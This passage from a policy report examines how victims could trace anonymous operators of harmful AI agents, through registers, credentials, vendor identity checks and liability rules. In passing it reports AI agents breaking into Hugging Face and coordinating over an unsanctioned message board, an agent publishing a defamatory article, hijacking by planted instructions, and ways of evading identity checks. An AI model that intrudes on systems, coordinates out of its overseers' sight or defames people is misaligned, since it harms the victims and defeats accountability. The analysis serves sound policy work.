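The proposal's weakest point for victims is limited liability. If an A-corp has $5,000 and its agent causes $200,000 of harm, the victim can collect only $5,000, even after identifying the owner on the first day. The owner would have no financial reason to buy the $30,000 precaution in the earlier example, even if victims always identified the owner and won in court. *How to Count AIs* answers that courts can hold owners personally liable if they put too little money into an A-corp or use it to hide fraud. It is also open to unlimited liability if experience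 shows a need for it. A minimum capital requirement would be more predictable for victims than a lawsuit over whether the owner had put in enough money.

The article's position on privacy isn't entirely consistent. Under its proposal, an A-corp's credential need not reveal the owner in ordinary dealings, but changes of ownership would go on the public record. If anyone can search that record, they can use the credential to find the owner's name. Lawmakers would have to choose between an open ownership register and a sealed one.

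Some critics oppose letting AI systems control companies at all. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because they would be most useful for crime. An A-corp could also move to a country with lax rules, or accumulate resources for an AI that is only pretending to share human goals. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments could control access to American markets and computing power, that AI systems would seek resources anyway, and that courts can confiscate assets they can see. It proposes taxes and redistribution to address inequality. These replies assume that regulators can still control A-corps that may become very rich.

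Recent American experience with ownership registers is discouraging. Congress required many companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted companies created in the United States.

### Bills before Congress

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a federal register of agent providers. The bill began as a draft in June. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

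The bill is mainly about consumer choice. Large platforms would have to let people use outside agents to shop, post and manage accounts. In return, agent providers would have to register with the FTC, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers. The June draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

The draft's definition of a provider includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves, so self-hosting would not exempt anyone. If the FTC allowed it, a provider could register by vouching for itself. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, so someone who registered under a false name might go unnoticed for months.

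CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way to establish human ownership of agents. For most agents, however, the list would name only the company that supplies them. That company would know its customers, but the bill's June draft doesn't give a victim the right to ask for a customer's name. The draft requires agents to keep records of their actions and show them to the user, who can also tell the agent to delete them. An operator who expected a lawsuit could delete the best evidence, unless another law required them to keep it.

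Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't cover agents that control an ordinary browser and act as the user. The bill also doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

Representative Laurel Lee's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require bots, including AI agents, to disclose their identity and purpose. It would ban undisclosed bots that are likely to damage or burden a website, as well as disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI. Each violation could cost up to $53,000. Only the FTC and state officials could sue, although a state could seek damages for its residents.

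The bill creates no register, and the "identity" it requires appears to be the bot's, not the operator's. A bot would identify itself partly through its user-agent string, a line of text that gives the software's name. The bill requires the string to be accurate, but any program can copy another program's string, so a site can't check its accuracy without something like a digital signature.

New York's legislature passed a related bill in June 2026 that covers only visits to news sites. According to the New York State Senate, a crawler would have to name the company behind its software. For a free program such as OpenClaw, that would not identify the person running it. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill still needed the governor's approval when the session ended, and Clark Hill's *New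 York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that she would wait until after the November election.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is less relevant to anonymous operators than its sponsors' statements suggest. Representative Josh Gottheimer says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). But *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes the bill as covering agents inside an organisation's own networks. The bill directs NIST to write standards for finding and listing those agents and keeping tamper-proof logs. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors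 to meet them.

A hospital that followed the standards could spot an unfamiliar agent and cut it off more quickly. The hospital's logs might also provide good evidence for a lawsuit. But the bill doesn't create a public register or require outside operators to identify themselves.

### Estonia's agent code and rules elsewhere

Under Estonia's plan, a person could register an extra code for an AI agent acting on their behalf (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). A shared register would store the code, and the authorities could check there whose agent it was. The government first planned to let companies register too and to allow several agents per person, but it has since narrowed the plan to individuals with one agent each.

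Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's online government services, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. It advised ministries not to approve the draft as written. One of its managers, Arne Ansper, said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent that was less secure than their own ID. By the October 2026 deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

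Ansper's criticism also applies to tracing. If an agent only states its code and doesn't sign with a key, anyone who learns the code can use it, and the register will lead to the wrong person.

China already has something close to a sealed register, though for people rather than agents. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required platforms to verify users' real identities before letting them post, though users can still display a nickname. In July 2025, the government opened a voluntary national system that lets people log in with an online number and certificate without showing the platform their name. An agent that posts through a verified account can be traced to the account holder, who may not be the person running it.

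Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations give agents identities linked to an accountable person or department, but compliance is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, and it creates a public database of high-risk systems. Neither rule would normally identify a private person who runs an agent at home.

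The table applies the plans to an agent like MJ Rathbun, assuming that its operator obeyed the rules.

| Plan | What the operator or agent must disclose | What the victim could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | The provider's registration, or the operator's if they run the agent themselves | Perhaps a registration, if GitHub has enough American users to be covered |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | The bot's identity and purpose | Probably the name of the software |
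| New York bill | The company behind the software | Nothing, because GitHub isn't a news site |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing to outsiders | Nothing |
| Estonian agent code | A code linked to a person | That the authorities could identify an Estonian operator |

### What number plates and drones show

Gottheimer's comparison with cars is a fair test, because drivers have to display their plates to strangers. Compliance is high. The British government's 2023 roadside survey found that only 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, though it relied on reading plates and so would have missed cars with copied ones. Cars are expensive and easy to see, and the police can stop one that has no plate.

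Even a genuine number plate may not be enough to identify the driver. Bianca Cameron, whose case against an unknown driver reached the UK Supreme Court, had the car's registration number but still could not find out whom to sue. The register led to the car's keeper, as intended, but the keeper refused to say who had been driving and was convicted for refusing. The insurer believed that the name on the insurance policy was fictitious.

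Drones are a closer match because their operators can be out of sight. Under the Remote ID rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), most drones that require registration must broadcast an identification number, their position and the position of the operator's controls. Members of the public can receive the broadcast with a phone, but they can't look up the owner's name. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a drone user's claim that the rule was an unconstitutional search.

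The FAA struggled to put this system of sealed identities into practice. It delayed enforcement by six months, until March 2024, partly because add-on devices for older drones were in short supply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that year that many police forces knew little about Remote ID and had no easy way to use the FAA's registration data.

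The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. At that rate, it would have received more than 2,000 from October 2022 to June 2024, a period in which it proposed fines against 27 people. These figures don't give a compliance rate, since some sightings are mistaken and the fines covered several kinds of offence, but they suggest that an identifier needs officials who can check it and are willing to act.

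An AI agent without an identifier can be harder to detect than a drone that doesn't broadcast one, because the drone is still visible in the sky, while the agent can look like an ordinary person using a website.

### Whether wrongdoers would register

An operator who plans a fraud has no reason to register under their own name. Supporters of identifiers reply that the operator may have no choice if sites turn away unidentified agents. *How to Count AIs* doesn't expect sites to do so voluntarily, because some benefit from anonymous customers and others would prefer not to check who their customers are. The victim of an accident or a deepfake never chose to deal with the agent, and so had no chance to turn it away. The article therefore proposes requiring agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

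The article would place no new identification burden on people acting for themselves, so an unregistered agent could pretend to be a person. The FTC rejected a do-not-email register in 2004 because it couldn't identify senders who ignored the register, and signed requests would identify only the agents that sign them.

Some evidence suggests that operators disguise their bots when sites block them. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising some of its crawlers as an ordinary Chrome browser on sites that had blocked them. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's crawlers made 20 to 25 million openly identified requests a day and 3 to 6 million disguised ones. Perplexity disputed the accusation and said Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. If Cloudflare was right, a known company with a reputation to protect disguised between a tenth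 and a quarter of its crawler requests.

Sites can try to detect disguised agents, but they will also block some people. Suppose a site has a million visits a day, and 10,000 of them are from agents posing as people. A detector that catches 80% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would block 8,000 agents and 9,900 people, which few businesses would accept.

Limiting unidentified accounts is more practical than refusing them outright. A site could let such an account read freely but post only a few times a day, whether a person or an agent runs it. Most people would hardly notice, while an agent as active as MJ Rathbun would soon reach the limit. The operator would then have to identify themselves, open many accounts or accept a much less useful agent. A posting limit wouldn't have prevented the article about Shambaugh, which took only one post.

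Sites could also ask people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes that a trusted body issue each person a limited number of anonymous credentials. But people could hand their credentials to agents, and a fully anonymous credential doesn't help a victim identify anyone.

Identifiers would therefore help most in tracing careless operators who had no plan to cause harm when they registered. These could include many people who run self-hosted agents, situation (b) in this report. A self-hosted agent can sign requests with a key on its operator's computer, so a site can recognise the agent even though no vendor has a log.

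Identifiers would help least against break-ins. An intruder exploits a security flaw or uses someone else's password, and a site can't refuse a visitor it mistakes for an employee.

### Stolen and lent credentials

If refusal worked, criminals would want other people's identifiers. Someone who copies an agent's private key can sign as that agent, and the signature will lead to the key's owner. Issuers can limit the damage by issuing short-lived certificates and cancelling those whose keys are stolen. The operator can keep the key in a security chip that prevents it from being copied. An intruder who controls the computer can still use the chip to sign, but only while they have access.

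An agent's signature is valid even if instructions planted on a web page have hijacked the agent. Courts should therefore treat a valid signature as strong evidence of whose agent acted, and decide fault at trial.

Some people would lend or sell their identifiers, as they already do with bank accounts. One response is a rule like New York's for cars, which makes the owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with permission. A similar rule for identifiers would give victims a defendant and discourage lending, but many of the people who sell their identity for $50 could not pay a judgment. The rule would also need an exception for theft. Dishonest owners would then claim that someone had stolen their identifiers, so the rule would have to specify who has the burden of proof.

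### Chains of sub-agents

An agent often delegates part of a task to other agents. Delegation tokens can preserve the chain of authority from the operator if each agent passes on no more authority than it has. For example, an operator might authorise an agent to spend $100, and that agent might authorise a sub-agent to spend $20 of it within the next hour. A shop that receives the order can check every signature back to the operator's. If the sub-agent tries to spend $30, the shop refuses the order.

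The chain can break when an agent hires someone else's service. Under the June draft of the U.S. Senate bill, an agent couldn't pass its authority to another company's AI without the user's specific permission, and the new agent would owe the same duties. This would stop an agent from handing the task to a service that keeps no records without the user knowing. It might also create so many permission requests that users approve them without reading.

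Agents can also cooperate without delegating any authority. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a METR investigation that found more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board around the Hugging Face intrusion. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents carried out the attack. A record of formal permissions would not have shown what each agent learned from the others, but it could have shown that one company was running them all, which would have been enough to identify a defendant.

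### Anonymous speech

An American law that made every agent display its operator's name would face a serious constitutional challenge. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio and signed some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. Ohio said it needed the law to prevent fraud and libel, but the court noted that the state had other laws against those and that this one also applied to leaflets that were true.

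The same objection would apply to a law that made operators put their names on every harmless blog post an agent wrote. A state could answer that McIntyre wrote her own leaflets, while an operator may never read what the agent publishes. It could also argue that an agent can publish far more than one person can, so its victims need more help. No court is known to have decided whether these differences matter.

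A sealed identity would be easier to defend. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado law that made people collecting signatures for ballot petitions wear name badges. The court contrasted the badges with a separate rule that made collectors submit a sworn statement of their name and address with the completed petition. The badge exposed collectors to harassment while they were trying to persuade strangers, but the statement did not, because it was submitted later. An issuer's sealed record is more like the sworn statement than the badge, and it is more private because Colorado's statements were public.

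A law requiring agent identifiers only for payments, bookings and access to other people's systems would raise fewer speech problems than one that covered blog posts, but it would leave out defamation, the harm in the MJ Rathbun case. Private websites have more freedom because the First Amendment restricts only the government. GitHub, for example, could already require agents to carry identifiers under its own rules.

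### Surveillance and data leaks

Identifiers could expose far more people than the few whose agents cause harm. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of the agent's requests could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine its records from many sites.

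If sites check each request's agent identifier against a central register, the register's operator can see which sites every agent visits and when. Similarly, browsers used to check with certificate issuers whether a website's certificate was still valid, which showed the issuers who was visiting which site. In 2025, Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its service for these checks, mainly for privacy reasons. Agents can avoid the problem by carrying short-lived certificates that sites check without contacting anyone.

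The database of names can also leak. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services run by one company. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year because it found too little public benefit to justify restricting speech. By one widely reported official estimate, the share of malicious comments had fallen by only about one percentage point, so most people who wrote abuse apparently continued even though they knew the authorities could identify them.

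## Identity checks by model vendors and compute providers

A website can't easily refuse an unidentified agent, because the agent can pass for a person. A model vendor can check identity more easily, because customers need an account, or a reseller who has one, to use its model, and the vendor can ask for a passport before giving access. Banks have run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like this for decades, and American phone companies have a looser duty to know their callers. Model vendors began asking some customers for identity documents in 2025, although American law doesn't generally require it.

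### The parts of a KYC programme

The rules for American banks grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. They have six parts:

1. **Identification.** The customer gives a name, date of birth, address and identification number before the bank opens the account.
2. **Verification.** The bank compares these details with a document, such as a passport, or with an independent database.
3. **Beneficial ownership.** If the customer is a company, the bank finds out who is behind it. This means anyone who owns at least 25%, plus one person who controls it.
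4. **Monitoring.** The bank watches for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer.
5. **Record keeping.** The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.
6. **Disclosure.** The bank reports suspicious activity to the Treasury and answers subpoenas.

Someone who wants to sue an agent's operator needs a true name, so identification and verification matter most. The records must also survive until a court asks for them. Disclosure in banking mainly serves the government. A bank can't show a private claimant its reports of suspicious activity, although the claimant can subpoena ordinary account records. Beneficial ownership matters when the account belongs to a shell company, which has no real business. Monitoring mainly prevents harm, but it can help a claimant if the vendor keeps records of flagged sessions longer.

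Unlike a bank transfer, which identifies the account that received it, a libellous blog post doesn't show which model account was used to write it. A copy of the operator's passport won't help the victim if the vendor has deleted the logs that could link the post to the operator's account. OpenAI's usual retention period for API abuse-monitoring logs has been 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years.

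Suppose 70% of anonymous operators use a vendor's model, and the vendor has checked the identity behind 30% of their accounts. Suppose also that the name on file is the operator's own in 80% of the checked accounts, and that the vendor can still match the harm to a session in half of all cases. The vendor can then identify about 8% of anonymous operators from its records (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5).

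| Change | Operators identified |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Logs last longer, so 90% of cases can be matched | 15% |
| The vendor checks every account | 28% |
| Both | 50% |

OpenAI keeps no log of some customers' prompts and replies. It deletes them as soon as it has processed them, under an arrangement called zero data retention. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, describes a system that OpenAI is testing with some of these customers. Software looks for patterns of misuse across sessions and produces a narrow warning about the type of activity, without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the outlet that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. This suits a bank investigating its own employees, but it leaves the best evidence with the wrongdoer when the wrongdoer is the customer.

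### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). A new user can now open a ChatGPT account without a phone number. A developer needs one only to create a first API key, as OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains.

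Some products have stricter checks. In 2025, OpenAI introduced "Verified Organisation" status for access to its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported that one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so a person willing to lend a passport could have verified about four organisations a year. OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, has a tighter limit of one account or organisation per person and doesn't mention a 90-day period.

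OpenAI may ask for business verification, identity verification or both. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. OpenAI's published list of the information it asks businesses for doesn't include the names of their owners. An individual shows an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie.

A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access, so an operator satisfied with a model outside the restricted group may never have to show an ID document. OpenAI also asks users for ID on other occasions as a compliance and security measure, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

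Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers for an identity check: access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems.

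The arrangement keeps passports separate from conversations, but a court can still obtain the passports. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, and allows disclosure when valid legal process requires it. A claimant would probably send the subpoena to Anthropic, since American courts can order a company to produce records it controls even if someone else stores them. The claimant would still have to tell Anthropic which account to look up.

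A vendor may know little about its users. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic couldn't feasibly filter users by nationality across global cloud platforms, and that a shutdown followed. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to customers cleared by the US government. A vendor can vet every customer on a short list, but vetting everyone with an API key is much harder.

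### Google and the hosts of open-weight models

Google required less identifying information. In 2025, anyone with a Google account could get an API key for its Gemini models and use a free tier without a payment card. Google kept prompts and replies for 55 days to detect abuse, longer than OpenAI did, but these logs might identify only an email account opened under a false name.

Several companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API. In 2025, two of them, Together AI and Groq, let developers sign up with an email address or an existing online account. RunPod and Vast.ai rented out graphics processors by the hour, and customers could run any model on them. Both accepted cryptocurrency as well as cards. None of the four companies routinely asked small customers for a passport.

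A claimant can still learn something from such hosts if they take card payments, because a card payment can be traced to a bank that has done KYC checks on the customer. A cryptocurrency payment doesn't provide this link unless it came from an exchange that verifies its users. These hosts also have less reason than OpenAI to restrict access, because a customer they turn away can run the same model elsewhere.

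### Routers and resellers

A model router, or gateway, passes customers' requests to several vendors' models. The router holds the account with each vendor, so a vendor's log may show only the router. Since 20 November 2026, anyone who gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed OpenAI's prior approval. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved companies must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement.

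An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval. A company that sells ready-made agents might therefore argue that it is exempt, even though its customers can direct the agents as they please. OpenAI's published conditions also don't require collecting customers' real names.

Routers can instead give each customer a safety identifier, a code that stays the same from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to hash the username or email address (turn it into a scrambled string) so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the user is. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off everyone else on the account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement for requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

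The identifier helps a victim trace the customer behind a session. The vendor finds the session and its code, and the router looks up which customer has that code. The victim needs a second subpoena to get this from the router. If it matched the earlier estimate for a subpoena to a model vendor, it would add six weeks and $3,200 to the search. The search would still fail if the router had asked only for an email address.

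The codes are often missing, too. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes them as recommended but not required. When a request has no user code, OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, sends it under a single identity for the whole customer account. If that customer is a business with 10,000 users, the request can be traced only to the business unless it kept its own logs.

Other resellers depend on anonymity. A commentary on OpenAI's approval rule, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes services that use pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. It also describes b.ai, a service that looks legal, has more than two million users, and offers blockchain log-ins and anonymous payment. The commentary argues that b.ai will have to change its business or give up OpenAI's models.

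Such services can also mislead a victim about which vendor to ask. *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit of unofficial APIs cited by Huxiu, could not confirm in 45.83% of tests that the service was supplying the advertised model. An operator could honestly tell a court that the agent ran on one company's model when its requests had gone to another's. *Your Agent Is Mine*, also cited by Huxiu, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that nine inserted malicious code into what they passed on. An agent could therefore do harm because of its reseller rather than its operator.

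### Duties aimed at foreign rivals

Most American proposals for identity checks are about keeping computing power from foreign hackers and competitors. They would help a victim only by accident.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which appears never to have become a final rule, came closest to bank rules. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to record payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses used for access, and keep these records for two years after the account was last used or closed.

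A claimant would find those records very useful if a foreign operator had rented a machine from an American host. For an American customer, the host would only have had to establish that the customer wasn't foreign. The proposal also concerned services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably didn't cover an ordinary model API.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks on customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. A threshold that high spares ordinary customers the paperwork, but it also misses nearly every agent operator, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left a similar gap.

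The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is narrower still. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, a data centre almost certainly has to find out which of its large customers are Chinese, but the rule gives it no reason to look closely at someone in Ohio who rents one machine.

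Anthropic's own policy has a similar purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that since 12 November, Anthropic's published terms have barred companies with headquarters or majority owners in unsupported regions. To enforce this, Anthropic needs to know something about who owns its business customers. That information could help a victim trace a shell company to its owners, but not identify an individual.

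Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a public register of AI models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would require vendors to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. The law firm's summary doesn't mention any duty to identify the people who use the models.

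China's 2023 regulations on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated text, require providers to authenticate the real identities of even ordinary users, for example by phone or ID number. Providers can't offer publishing services to anyone they haven't authenticated. The EU's AI Act imposes no comparable duty on model vendors, though a voluntary code under it suggests vetting API users as one possible safeguard.

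| Measure | Status | Whom it identifies | Use to a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal | No final rule | Foreign cloud customers | High if a foreign operator rented a machine |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal | Buyers of very large amounts of computing power | Very low |
| November 2026 chip rule | In force | Chinese companies that use a lot of computing power | Very low |
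| Secure AI Act | Introduced | Model vendors | None |
| China's deep synthesis rules | In force | Ordinary users | High if a court can reach the Chinese provider |

A law designed for victims would instead cover domestic as well as foreign customers, however much computing power they use. It would require vendors to keep records linking each customer to their sessions at least until the usual deadline to sue, and let a private claimant ask a court for the customer's name.

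### Stolen, borrowed and forged identities

A stolen API key, like those the Storm-2139 group used, bypasses identity checks. Vendors can limit the damage by asking for a new one when an account's location or pattern of use suddenly changes, but a thief who uses a busy company's key sparingly may not stand out.

Borrowing an identity takes less skill. An operator pays somebody to show a passport, take a selfie and hand over the account. Because OpenAI allows only one account per person, the operator needs a new helper after each ban, which is expensive for someone who runs hundreds of accounts but hardly affects someone who needs only one. If better tracing raised an operator's expected payment to $36,000, as in the earlier hypothetical, hiring a helper for a few hundred dollars would clearly be worthwhile.

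A claimant can still question the helper, who may have kept messages or received a payment from the operator. The vendor also has the network addresses the operator later used to access the account. Forged documents leave a claimant with fewer leads. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media bought a fake ID for $15 from a service called OnlyFake and used a picture of it to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

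OpenAI and Anthropic both reject screenshots and photocopies, which would stop the simplest version of that trick. A live selfie adds another obstacle, although software can now replace a face in a video feed. Checking the document number against the issuing government's records would be a stronger check, but many governments don't give private companies access to those records.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

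Vendors' checks don't cover a self-hosted agent, so the checks' reach depends on how much an operator gives up by switching to an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmarks that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

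If a closed model gained a new hacking ability in January and its vendor checked every customer's identity, an operator who refused the check could expect to download a model with a similar ability by July or August. If the new ability were for general work instead, the wait would end around April. The delay in hacking ability gives software companies time to fix some of the flaws that the new model can find. But vendors' checks can't be the main way of identifying operators, because anyone can already download models with the abilities that agents needed to cause last year's harms.

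The capability gap between open-weight and proprietary models hardly matters for defamation, because an open-weight model from 2025 could write a convincing 1,100-word attack on a volunteer programmer. Such a model could also write most scam emails and fake reviews.

The comparison does overstate what people can do at home. It matches the best open-weight model with the best closed one, and most operators would have to rent machines to run the open-weight model. If compute providers verified their customers too, the checks would cover everyone who rents and miss mainly those who own powerful hardware or settle for a smaller, weaker model. That is the best argument for including compute providers in a scheme meant to help victims, but the scheme would need a much lower threshold than the one Egan and Heim had in mind.

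### What banks catch and what it costs

Banks have long run KYC checks, but the results against crime overall are not encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, concluded that authorities seize or freeze probably about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money recovered.

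Both estimates depend on guesses about how much criminal money exists. They also do not measure how often banks can correctly name an account holder, which is what a claimant needs. A bank can fail to notice a fraudster for years and still give a court the correct name when asked. However, the name often belongs to a money mule, a person who lets criminals use their account.

To test whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman sent them thousands of emails for *Global Shell Games* (2014), posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. Firms in notorious tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that enforcement matters more than a country's reputation.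 An anonymous operator needs only one careless vendor, so average compliance is a poor guide to who gets through.

The costs are proportionally higher for small firms. The Government Accountability Office examined eleven American banks in 2020 and found that they spent between about $14,000 and $21 million a year on direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. This was about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest banks and less than 1% at the largest. Requiring every model host to check identities would probably have a similar effect and favour the big vendors that already have a contractor like Persona.

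### Leaks, exclusion and private use

Every identity check adds to the documents that can be stolen. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had breached a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent their ID only to appeal a decision about their age. Using a contractor for identity checks, as Anthropic does, keeps the images off the model vendor's systems but makes the contractor a more attractive target, particularly if it serves many vendors.

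A provider could delete the selfie after the check and keep only the name, date of birth and document number. The claimant would lose little, because a court needs a name and address, not a photograph. But if the operator later says that somebody else used their passport, the selfie would have been the best evidence of whether that is true.

Some honest people can't pass identity checks. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents that vendors won't take. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts temporary paper IDs or digital driving licences. People from unsupported countries, refugees and people whose papers have expired are likely to have the most trouble. OpenAI's staff can't manually override a failed result.

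The loss of private use is harder to measure. People ask models about illnesses, debts, abusive partners and misconduct at work. Some will ask less once they have shown a passport, because the company can then connect their questions to their name, and a court or government can demand both. Conversations can also end up in lawsuits that have nothing to do with the people who wrote them, as ChatGPT logs did in the newspapers' copyright case. Those logs were anonymised, but a universal identity check would make it easier to identify the users.

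### Checking everyone or checking by risk

Banks apply basic checks to all customers and ask more questions of those who seem riskier. OpenAI and Anthropic so far require document checks only for some customers and uses.

Suppose a vendor has a million API customers, 500 of whom will run a harmful agent this year. An identity check costs $3 per customer, turns away 2% of honest customers, and reveals the true names of 80% of harmful operators. The vendor could check everyone, or only the 50,000 customers who want its riskiest capabilities, a group that includes 150 of the 500.

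| | Everyone | Riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Harmful operators with a true name on file | 400 | 120 |
| Honest customers turned away | 19,990 | 997 |

Checking everyone puts 280 more names on file. For each extra name, it costs about $10,000 more and excludes 68 more customers. If half of the 500 harmful operators responded by moving to open-weight models, the universal check would get only 200 names, and each of the 80 extra names would cost about $36,000. Mexico had similarly disappointing results when it required people to register prepaid SIM cards in 2009. It repealed the law three years later, after reports of extortion calls had risen.

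The cheaper scheme can miss operators whose agents cause harm, because vendors define risk mainly by what a malicious person could do with a model. That definition covers hacking and biology but not fixing bugs in a plotting library, so the operator of MJ Rathbun would have looked harmless under almost any such test until the article appeared.

Vendors could also require an identity check when an account appears to run autonomously. An account that sends requests around the clock for days probably belongs to an agent that nobody is watching closely, and the vendor can detect this pattern without reading the requests. Many businesses run such agents legitimately, but they can usually prove their identity easily. A student who chats for an hour in the evening would not trigger a check.

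A vendor could also wait for a credible complaint, then suspend the matching account until its holder verifies their identity. Few guilty operators would comply, but those who refused would lose the account, and the vendor could preserve the payment records and logs for a court. This approach depends on how reliably the agent can be traced to the right account. It also needs a penalty for false complaints, or people would use it to silence agents that had merely criticised them.

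The same demand would also work for an agent whose operator has abandoned it. A vendor could ask the holder of any long-running account to confirm once a year that they are still in charge, and suspend the account if nobody answers. The vendor would have to send the request somewhere the agent can't reply, such as the operator's phone.

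## Making others pay when the operator is never found

Some operators will stay hidden however well vendors check identities and courts enforce subpoenas. Their victims can collect only from somebody else, such as a company that supplied part of the agent, an insurer or a fund. Many of those suppliers took reasonable care, so being easy to find is not a good enough reason to make them pay.

### When to charge a gatekeeper

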